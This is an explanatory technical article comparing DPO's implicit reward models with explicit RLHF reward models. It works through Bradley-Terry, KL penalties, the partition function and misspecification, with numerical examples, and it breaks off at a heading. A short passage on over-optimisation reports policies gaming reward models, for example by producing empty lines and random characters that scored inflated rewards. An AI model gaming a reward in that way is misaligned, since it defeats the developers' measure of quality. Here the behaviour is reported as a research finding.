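# Implicit reward models in direct preference optimisation and how they compare with explicit reward models

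## What is a reward model, and how is one trained separately?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. In RLHF, developers first train a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for better responses. They then use that number to train the language model. DPO has no separate reward model, but the language model it produces still defines a reward, which anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute. Researchers call this an implicit reward model and call the separately trained kind explicit. Explicit reward models came first, and researchers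 use them as the standard for judging implicit ones.

### The probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the part of the response written so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along the response gives the probability of the whole:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

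Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and y₁, y₂, y₃ are its tokens. The language model is written π, for "policy", the reinforcement learning term researchers use for a model in training. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is the product, 0.18. These products shrink fast (a hundred tokens at 0.5 each give less than 10⁻³⁰), so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

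In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) divide a language model's computation into two parts. The backbone, a neural network, turns the text so far into a long list of numbers called the hidden representation. The unembedding matrix turns the hidden representation into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula (the softmax) converts the scores into probabilities. An explicit reward model keeps the backbone and discards the unembedding matrix.

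### Preference pairs

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human feedback to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. They had contractors compare clips of one to two seconds instead of giving each clip a numerical score. They found that comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains and equally useful for learning what people prefer. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. Labellers who make comparisons also don't have to keep a numerical scale consistent from one day to the next.

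Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the approach to pretrained language models. With 5,000 comparisons, they could change the style of a model's text continuations. With 60,000, they trained summarisers that copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers rated these summaries highly, perhaps because they relied on simple heuristics. A reward model learns any such heuristics from the labellers' comparisons.

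Judges also disagree. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. To gather data faster, they showed each labeller between four and nine responses to rank. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairs.

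### The Bradley-Terry model

Turning comparisons into rewards takes an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a reward r(x, y) and sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here, σ is the logistic function, and the difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. Margins of 0, 1 and 2 give preference probabilities of 0.5, 0.73 and 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

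The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so rewards of 3 and 2 predict the same preferences as rewards of 103 and 102. The constant added could even be different for every prompt without changing the predictions. Preference pairs therefore don't determine how good a response is in absolute terms, or whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another. Practitioners set the zero point by convention. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted their rewards so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. The derivation of DPO depends on being able to shift the rewards for each prompt without changing the predicted preferences.

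The Bradley-Terry model is an idealisation. Because it gives each response a single score, it cannot represent a group of people who on balance prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also implies that the chance of a labelling mistake approaches zero as the gap between two scores grows, but a tired labeller will sometimes click the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random. The losses in the two OpenAI papers on language models, by Stiennon and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues, do not include this assumption.

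### The explicit reward model and its loss

To build an explicit reward model, developers take a language model, remove the unembedding matrix and put a linear layer in its place. The backbone reads the prompt and the complete response and produces a hidden representation h(x, y). The linear layer is a list of weights u of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the reward:

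r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

The score depends on the response only through the model's hidden representation of it. Stiennon and colleagues started from a model they had already trained to summarise and gave the new layer random initial weights.

Training then makes the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. Writing y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

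loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

and the training procedure lowers its average over all pairs. When the two rewards are equal the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1 and rises to 1.31 when it trails by 1. The strength of the correction on each pair is proportional to the probability that the current rewards give to the wrong ordering, so a pair with a wide margin in the right direction hardly moves the weights, while a badly misordered one moves them a good deal.

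The procedure is ordinary supervised learning, but it overfits easily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass because each response appeared in several pairs. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented this. They also used 6-billion-parameter reward models throughout, even for a 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training at the larger size could be unstable. An explicit reward model can differ in size from the policy it is used to train, unlike an implicit one, which includes the policy.

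### The three stages of RLHF

Reward modelling is the second of three stages in the pipeline that Ouyang and colleagues describe. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, a pretrained model learns to imitate responses written by people; they used about 13,000 prompts. For reward modelling, they had labellers rank responses to 33,000 prompts. The third stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable, keeping each change small. Reinforcement learning is necessary because the policy writes by randomly sampling discrete tokens, and ordinary gradient methods cannot pass a correction from the score back through the sampling step.

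Maximising the reward alone would be reckless, so the third stage also charges the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the model that came out of the first stage. That copy is the reference model, π_ref. The objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where E denotes the average over training prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average, over responses that the policy produces, of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). For a single response the quantity to maximise is therefore

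r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

The coefficient β scales the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Suppose training has made a response ten times as probable as it was under the reference model. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the penalty on that response is 0.23 units of reward at β = 0.1 and 2.3 units at β = 1. A large β therefore keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a β near zero lets it maximise reward with almost no constraint.

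According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its responses similar to those on which the reward model was fitted. To measure what happens when the penalty is too weak, they trained policies against one reward model with different values of β and asked labellers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the predicted reward kept rising while the labellers' preference fell, a problem researchers call over-optimisation. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement.

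It can take crude forms. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) describes early PPO runs in which the policy soon produced empty lines, random characters and unfinished word endings, which earned inflated rewards as the KL divergence rose sharply. The researchers stabilised training by rescaling the rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, after which learning was slow. Changing the mean is harmless, for the reason given above, but changing the scale alters the size of the reward relative to the penalty, much as choosing a new β would.

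Even so, the pipeline works. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters.

### Ranking accuracy and distribution shift

The usual test of a reward model is its ranking accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a success, so a model that gives every response the same score has an accuracy of 50%. The measure ignores how far apart the two rewards are. It requires only a reward for each response, so it applies to both implicit and explicit models.

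A reward model's accuracy may look modest but be close to the limit set by disagreement among labellers. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the preferences of the labellers who had supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6% accuracy. The labellers themselves agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. This agreement rate is only a rough ceiling, since a model that predicts the majority view could do somewhat better than one person predicting another. A reward model can also have a systematic fault despite good average accuracy. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model gave the correct version the higher score 97.2% of the time. But the model was biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher only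 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

Accuracy also depends on where the test pairs come from. Test pairs are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training pairs. Otherwise, there is a distribution shift. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, distinguish prompt shift from response shift, while Razin and colleagues distinguish token-level shift from domain shift.

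| Shift | What differs from the training data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt shift | The source of the prompts | Training on summaries of Reddit posts, testing on summaries of news articles |
| Response shift | The source of the responses, with prompts of the same kind | Training on an existing set of chat responses, testing on fresh answers from another model |
| Token-level shift | The wording of the responses, with similar meaning | Testing on paraphrases, or on French and Spanish translations |
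| Domain shift | The kind of task | Training on general chat, testing on mathematics or code |

The categories overlap. A paraphrase is a response from a new source, and a move from chat to code changes prompts and responses together. Two papers that both report accuracy "out of distribution" may have measured quite different things. Response shift matters most directly for RLHF because the third stage creates it. As the policy moves away from the reference model, its responses increasingly differ from those in the preference pairs.

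### What DPO leaves out

In DPO, Rafailov and colleagues keep the preference pairs, the Bradley-Terry model, the reference model and the same KL-penalised objective. They usually start from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. They remove the separate reward model and the whole PPO stage, including the sampling of new responses during training. Instead, DPO trains the policy directly on the fixed preference pairs. Its logistic loss has the same form as the one above, but replaces r(x, y) with a quantity computed from the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the response.

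## How does DPO turn a language model into a reward model?

In the DPO loss, the implicit reward, β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), replaces r(x, y). It is positive for responses that training has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable. Rafailov and colleagues derive it by starting from a policy and working out which reward it would maximise, whereas developers using RLHF start from a reward and search for the policy that maximises it, less the KL penalty.

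We can check every step using a hypothetical prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the reference model favours the worst response. Let β be 1.

### The best policy for a known reward

The objective is the policy's average reward less the KL penalty. A policy that copies the reference model pays no penalty and earns the average reward, 0.7. A policy that always answers C earns 2 but pays a penalty of log(1 / 0.2) = 1.61, which leaves 0.39. The best policy lies somewhere between them, and it has an exact formula:

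π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

To apply it, multiply each reference probability by the exponential of the reward divided by β. This gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478 for A, B and C. These numbers add up to 2.793, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by 2.793 gives the optimal policy: 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The divisor is the partition function,

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ),

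where the sum runs over all possible responses. C has become the most probable response, but the penalty still leaves A with 18%. The objective now stands at 1.027.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that no policy does better. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). When this expression replaces the reward in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

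objective = β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π_opt ).

The term β log Z(x) does not depend on the policy. By Gibbs' inequality, the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective therefore reaches its maximum, β log Z(x), only at π_opt. In the example, this maximum is log 2.793 = 1.027. The reference model scores 0.7, which is lower by 0.327, its KL divergence from the optimal policy.

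*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives the same formula using Lagrange multipliers, a standard calculus method for maximising under a constraint. Here the constraint is that the probabilities add up to one. At the maximum, the net score (reward minus penalty) must be the same for every response. Otherwise, moving a little probability from a response with a lower net score to one with a higher net score would improve the policy. The net score is 0 + 1.027 for A, 1 + 0.027 for B and 2 − 0.973 for C, so all three equal 1.027.

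Halving β to 0.5 doubles the exponents. The multipliers for A, B and C become 1, 7.39 and 54.6, the partition function rises to 13.64, and the optimal policy's probabilities are 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801. With a weaker penalty, the policy moves much further towards C.

The formula is older than DPO. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as a Bayesian update in which the reference model is the prior, exp(r / β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. On this reading, lowering β makes the same reward stronger evidence.

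### Why nobody can compute the partition function

With only three possible responses, the formula makes reinforcement learning unnecessary. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different sequences of 100 tokens, and the partition function sums over all of them.

Sampling is an impractical way to estimate Z(x) when β is small. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) point out in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that Z(x) is the average of exp(r / β) over responses from the reference model, so one could draw some responses, score them and take the average. But the exponential gives rare, excellent responses an enormous weight. At β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's contribution by about 22,000. For rewards that follow a standard normal distribution, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate at this β takes approximately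 10⁴⁰ samples, because most of the true average comes from responses about ten standard deviations above the mean, which a sampler will practically never draw.

### From the policy back to the reward

Rafailov and colleagues avoid the partition function by arranging for it to cancel. They use the rearranged formula from the proof:

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Anyone who has both models can compute the log ratio for any response. The other term is unknown, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt, and in that difference the unknown term disappears:

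r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log( π_opt(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π_opt(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) )

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that the two models supply. The example gives these values:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Optimal policy, β = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Implicit reward, β = 1 | −1.027 | −0.027 | 0.973 |
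| Optimal policy, β = 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 |
| Implicit reward, β = 0.5 | −1.306 | −0.306 | 0.694 |

At β = 1, each implicit reward is the true reward minus 1.027, which is log Z. At β = 0.5, it is the true reward minus 1.306, which is half of log 13.64. In both cases C's reward is exactly 2 higher than A's, so the implicit and true rewards both predict that people will prefer C to A 88% of the time.

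Rafailov and colleagues repeat the derivation for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings of any length, and Z(x) cancels there too.

### The DPO loss

Up to this point the reward was known and the policy followed from it. In practice developers have only preference pairs. DPO therefore treats the policy in training as if it were already optimal for some reward, writes that reward as r̂(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), and fits it to the pairs with the usual reward-modelling loss:

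loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) )

DPO training adjusts the language model's own weights. Reinforcement learning is not needed afterwards, because the model is already the best policy for the reward it has learned.

That last property holds for any policy, however it was trained, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states it as a lemma. When r̂ is substituted into the formula for the optimal policy, exp(r̂ / β) equals π / π_ref, so the reference probabilities cancel and the result is π. Being optimal for its own implicit reward therefore doesn't show that a policy is good, because a badly trained policy is also optimal for its own implicit reward, which is a bad one.

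The reward is good because it fits people's choices. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are hidden, but we have a very large number of comparisons in which people prefer B to A 73% of the time, C to B 73% of the time and C to A 88% of the time. The average loss is lowest when the predicted preferences match these frequencies, which requires reward margins of 1, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the ratio of policy to reference probability must then be e times as large for B as for A, and e² times as large for C as for A. The only probabilities that satisfy this and add up to one are 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. DPO therefore finds the same policy that RLHF would find from the true rewards.

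The loss for each pair of responses is calculated from four numbers, the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and under the reference model. Before the first update the two models are identical, so every implicit reward is 0 and the loss on every pair is 0.69. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published is a few lines long and returns the implicit rewards along with the loss. Their default settings were β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers needed some time after the method's release in May 2023 to find suitable data and settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β, released in October 2023, was the first of many popular models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

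The reference model matters because every implicit reward is relative to it. Ideally, it is the model that generated the responses in the preference pairs. When that model was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a substitute on the chosen responses, which brought the reference model closer to the source of the data.

### Equivalence classes and Theorem 1

An implicit reward differs from the true reward by β log Z(x), and Rafailov and colleagues prove that this difference does not matter for RLHF. They define two reward functions as equivalent if the gap between them depends only on the prompt. For responses A, B and C, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are equivalent to rewards of 10, 11 and 12, and also to −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. This definition sorts all reward functions into classes of equivalent functions.

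Rewards in the same class predict the same preferences because all their margins are the same (Lemma 1). They also have the same optimal policy (Lemma 2). For example, adding 10 to every reward at β = 1 multiplies every term in the formula and the divisor Z(x) by e¹⁰, so the factor cancels. RLHF can therefore use any reward from the correct class.

Theorem 1 states that every class contains a reward that DPO can represent, which has the form β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) for some policy π. The theorem assumes that β is positive and that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. The proof takes any reward in the class and subtracts β log Z(x). This term depends only on the prompt, so the result stays in the class, and by the rearranged formula it equals β log( π_opt / π_ref ). Writing the reward in terms of a policy therefore excludes no pattern of preferences that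 the Bradley-Terry model permits.

"Some policy" here means any probability distribution. A real network may be unable to produce the required distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that DPO then learns an approximation that depends on how often each preference pair occurs in the data.

Rafailov and colleagues also show that each class has exactly one member of this form. Adding a constant c to the implicit rewards for a prompt would multiply all the policy's probabilities by exp(c / β), and they would no longer add up to one unless c were zero. The member that DPO selects is the one whose own partition function equals 1:

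Σ_y π_ref(y | x) × exp( r̂(x, y) / β ) = 1

In the example, the three terms of this sum are the optimal policy's probabilities, 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. A language model's softmax makes its probabilities add up to one, so DPO meets the condition without extra computation.

β and the reference model determine which member of the class this is. The two rows of implicit rewards in the table belong to one class, but their zero points differ. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) works through the theorem for a method that has no reference model and instead rewards the policy for staying random. The implicit reward is then α log π(y | x), where α sets the size of that incentive. With α = 1 and the same true rewards, the optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, so their implicit rewards are −2.408, −1.408 and −0.408. These are all negative because they are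 logarithms of probabilities, but the gaps between successive rewards are still 1.

### Comparing rewards across prompts

DPO never learns the offset β log Z(x), because it cancels. An implicit reward of 0 therefore means only that the policy and the reference model give a response the same probability. The offset is a kind of average of the rewards available for a prompt, with extra weight on the high ones. In the example with β = 1, it is 1.027, which is above the plain average of 0.7 and below the maximum of 2, so B has a slightly negative implicit reward even though its true reward is above the plain average. Rafailov and colleagues describe the human-written baselines in earlier RLHF work as single-sample estimates of this offset.

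Because the offset varies from prompt to prompt, implicit rewards for different prompts are not comparable. If a second prompt has three responses that all have a true reward of 3, the optimal policy matches the reference model on that prompt, so all three implicit rewards are 0. Response C to the original prompt has a true reward of 2 but an implicit reward of 0.973. Ranking the responses to both prompts by implicit reward would therefore put C first, even though its true reward is lower than that of every response to the second prompt.

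*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contains a similar calculation about whether to keep or replace an engine. The mileage corresponds to the prompt, and the decision corresponds to the response. At β = 0.5, the implicit rewards for both decisions are 0.761 too low when mileage is low and 0.101 too high when it is high, so the difference in reward between keeping and replacing is exactly right at both mileages.

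The offset does not affect ranking accuracy or the choice of the best of several answers to one question, because the responses being compared share a prompt. It does matter to a developer who wants to keep every response above a fixed score, or to find the prompts that a model handles worst.

Preference pairs do not determine the absolute level of an explicit reward model's scores for each prompt either, although the scores may happen to be comparable across prompts because of how the network generalises. Ortega (2026) reaches a general version of this result in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*. The change from a reference distribution to an updated one determines relative rewards within a context, but setting their absolute level requires an outside convention.

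In practice, developers can also give an explicit model other evidence, such as ratings of individual responses. DPO cannot use a rating of a single response. *GIFT* (2025) notes that a loss on one response would bring back Z(x), which only a pair can cancel. Matrenok and colleagues argue that this restriction wastes information when absolute scores exist, such as the share of tests a computer program passes. DPO learns only which of two programs is better, whether they pass 90% and 80% of their tests or 20% and 10%.

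They address this by changing the reward so that its partition function is known. They replace a response's reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses to that prompt that score no higher. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of the original rewards, so Z equals β(exp(1 / β) − 1) for every prompt. At β = 0.1, the offset is about 0.77. Training then makes a response more probable than it was under the reference model if it scores higher than about 77% of the reference model's responses, and less probable otherwise, without requiring a second response. However, because the quantile only ranks a response against others to the same prompt, the best of many poor answers to a hard question gets the same score as the best of many good answers to an easy one.

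### The gradient, term by term

The gradient of the loss shows how each pair changes the policy. For one pair it is

gradient = −β × σ( r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺) ) × [ ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) ],

where ∇ stands for the direction in the space of the model's weights that raises a quantity fastest. Training moves the weights against the gradient, which removes the minus sign.

The bracket directs the update towards raising the log-probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one. Since the loss depends only on the gap between them, the gap can also widen while both probabilities fall. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) attributes this tendency to the missing partition function.

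The factor σ( r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺) ) scales the update. As with an explicit reward model, this factor is the probability of the wrong ordering under the current rewards, so it is large for badly misordered pairs. It is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training. (The appendix to the DPO paper prints this factor with its sign reversed, but the main text has the correct version.)

In the example, once the policy has reached its optimum, a pair has a weight of 0.12 if the labeller chose C over A and 0.88 if the labeller chose A over C. Labellers choose C 88% of the time, so many small updates towards C balance a few large updates towards A, and the policy stops changing. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

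The reference model is frozen, so it contributes nothing to the bracket and affects training only through the weight, by determining the size of the current margin. The coefficient β appears both in front of the expression and inside the implicit rewards, where it controls how far the probabilities must move to produce a given margin. To reach a margin of 2 between C and A, the odds of C against A must grow by a factor of 7.4 at β = 1, 55 at β = 0.5, and about 485 million at the common setting of β = 0.1. Even the largest factor is less extreme for responses of several hundred tokens, because small changes at each token multiply together.

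### The two rewards side by side

An explicit and an implicit reward model can start from the same language model, train on the same preference pairs and minimise the same loss. Razin and colleagues stress that they differ only in how they compute the reward:

| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | u · h(x, y) | β log( π(y ∣ x) / π_ref(y ∣ x) ) |
| Use of the backbone | One hidden representation, computed after the whole response | One hidden representation before each token, which the unembedding matrix turns into a probability |
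| New weights | The linear layer u | None |
| Networks needed to score a response | One | Two, the policy and the reference model |
| Rewards before training | Arbitrary, if u starts with random weights | 0 for every response |
| Zero point for each prompt | Left open by the pairs | Set by the requirement that probabilities add up to one |

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens because it is built from log-probabilities. If the policy gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 and the reference model gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the whole reward comes from the middle token and equals β log 2, or 0.069 at β = 0.1. The explicit reward does not break down by token in this way. Unlike raising an explicit reward, raising the implicit reward for a given prompt and response necessarily makes the policy more likely to write that exact response.

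## When are the implicit and explicit routes equivalent?

Theorem 1 is about rewards and policies as mathematical functions. For DPO and RLHF to produce the same trained model, and for that model to be the best one possible, five conditions must hold:

- People's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model for some true reward.
- The policy class, meaning every distribution that the network can produce under some setting of its weights, contains the optimal policy. For RLHF, the reward model's class must also contain the true reward, up to a shift for each prompt.
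- The reference model gives every relevant response a probability above zero. Otherwise the optimal policy cannot use the response, and pairs sampled from the reference model never include it.
- There are enough comparisons to determine every preference probability.
- Training reaches the exact minimum of each loss and, in RLHF, the exact maximum of the KL-penalised objective.

Under these conditions, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that both routes reach the optimal policy. They score a policy by the KL-penalised objective, computed with the true reward.

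The first condition affects the quality of the result more than whether the two routes agree. If preferences are cyclic, there is no true reward to recover. But two equally flexible models that minimise the same loss on the same pairs still fit the same reward, so both routes can produce the same wrong policy.

None of the five holds fully in practice. For example, a dataset with one labelled pair per prompt cannot show that people prefer a response only 73% of the time. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) adds that common training practices such as early stopping and weight decay obscure the link between DPO and RLHF, because the derivation assumes unconstrained optimisation.

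Even when the implicit and explicit routes have the same optimum, their training updates can differ. Shi and colleagues study online DPO, which collects new preference labels on responses sampled during training. With a sampling scheme called PILAF, its gradient approximates that of the RLHF objective. The approximation gets worse as rewards grow larger or the current policy fits them badly. When they multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4 in an experiment, RLHF's advantage over online DPO grew with the multiplier.

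### When a model class is too small

A model class is misspecified if it cannot represent what it is supposed to learn. For example, suppose a prompt has three responses, D, E and F, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single weight, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Raising θ makes D more probable and E less probable. The probability of F always lies between the other two, so no value of θ makes both D and E more probable than F.

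Shi and colleagues use this class, with θ between −2 and 2, to construct cases in which each route outperforms the other. The table gives the scores at β = 1. In a "limited" reward class, F's reward is always the average of D's and E's, which is the same defect the policy class has.

| Reward class | Policy class | True rewards of D, E, F | RLHF | DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 12, 12, 0 | 11.59 | 11.59 | 11.59 |
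| Unrestricted | Limited | 12, 12, 0 | 9.93 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Limited | Unrestricted | 12, 12, 0 | 8.00 | 11.59 | 11.59 |
| Limited | Limited in the same way | 24, 12, 0 | 15.60 | 15.60 | 20.34 |

In the second row, RLHF learns the true reward and then searches for the best policy it can express. This only requires making F less probable, which RLHF can do by raising the probability of either D or E. At θ = 2, the policy gives D 86.7%, E 1.6% and F 11.7%. DPO instead fits three reward margins: 12 for D over F, 12 for E over F, and 0 between D and E. Raising θ improves the fit to the first margin but worsens the fit to the other two. The loss is lowest at θ = 0, so DPO stays at the reference model, as does online DPO with PILAF sampling. More generally, Shi and colleagues prove that DPO cannot beat RLHF when only the policy class is misspecified.

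In the third row, DPO does better than RLHF instead. The best fit within the limited reward class gives all three responses the same reward, which leaves reinforcement learning no difference to optimise, so it returns the reference model. DPO finds the optimal policy because it has no separate reward model in which information could be lost. When only the reward class is misspecified, DPO can never do worse than RLHF.

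When both classes have the same limits, the two routes fit the same reward and reach the same policy. Online DPO can still do better because it changes how much each error counts. The class has to misjudge some pair, and in the fourth row the difficult pair is E and F, because E is truly better but any policy that strongly favours D must put E last. This pair makes up a third of the comparisons between different responses when pairs are drawn from the reference model, but only 1.6% at the online solution, where D has 86.7% of the probability. Online DPO can therefore fit this pair poorly in order to favour D. RLHF fixes its reward model before the policy changes, so it cannot make this adjustment unless developers collect new comparisons.

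If one class contains the other, either route can perform better. In one of Shi and colleagues' constructions, the reward class contains only a single, incorrect reward, yet RLHF scores 0.729 to DPO's 0.667 because that reward happens to push the policy in a useful direction. In another, a more flexible reward class makes RLHF worse. The learned reward ranks responses correctly but is twice as large as it should be, so the policy moves too far from the reference model.

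Shi and colleagues also tested these predictions on GPT-2 large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness reward model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last block and linear layer. RLHF did better with the limited policy, and online DPO did better with the limited reward model. When both were limited, online DPO did better, which they attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two. In the limited-policy test, however, RLHF received the true reward directly, so that result doesn't show how RLHF would perform with a reward model learned from data.

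Either limit can arise in practice. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has the harder target, although the size of some reward models might suggest that the reward class is usually the weaker one. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model, for example, had 6 billion parameters, far fewer than their largest policy. But a reward model only scores a finished response, while an optimal policy has to set the probability of each token according to everything that could follow it, so each choice depends on both the reward and the reference model's probabilities. This fits the wider argument that judging an answer is easier than writing one, and it would explain why developers often get acceptable results from small reward models.

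### How the mix of pairs can reverse an order

In the second row of the table, DPO fails because it leaves the policy unchanged from the reference model. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* notes that this example depends on a symmetrical reward, and gives another example in which DPO makes the policy worse than the reference model.

The paper describes DPO as a projection. Imagine every possible reward function as a point in a space with one dimension for each combination of prompt and response. A policy with fewer weights than there are dimensions can express only the rewards on a thin surface within that space. If the true reward lies on the surface, DPO finds it. Otherwise, DPO picks the point on the surface whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, minimising

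Σ n(y, y′) × KL( true preference between y and y′ ‖ predicted preference ),

where n(y, y′) is the number of times that the dataset compares y with y′. The solution therefore depends on which pairs developers happened to collect, even with unlimited data and no labelling errors beyond those that the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

The paper's smallest counterexample uses the same one-weight policy. The true rewards of D, E and F are now 2, 3 and 1, so E is best. At β = 1, the implicit reward margin of D over F is θ and the margin of E over F is −θ. The true margins are 1 and 2, and no θ matches both.

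If almost all the comparisons are between D and F, DPO concentrates on making D better than F, which requires a positive θ. But a positive θ also moves probability away from E, the best response. If comparisons are spread evenly, the two pairs that contain E outweigh the pair of D and F, and θ becomes negative. These are the resulting policies at β = 1:

| | θ | D | E | F | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
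| Reference model | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | −0.43 | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 2.17 |
| DPO, 90% of pairs D against F, 5% each of the others | 0.60 | 0.541 | 0.162 | 0.296 | 1.87 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 2.42 |

With the unbalanced data, the policy ranks the best response last and gets a lower average reward than the reference model. RLHF with an accurate reward cannot do worse than the reference model in average reward, because keeping the reference model unchanged is always an option and incurs no penalty. The reference model assigns each of the three responses a probability of one third, so the failure does not come from responses missing from the reference model.

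### A proposed repair

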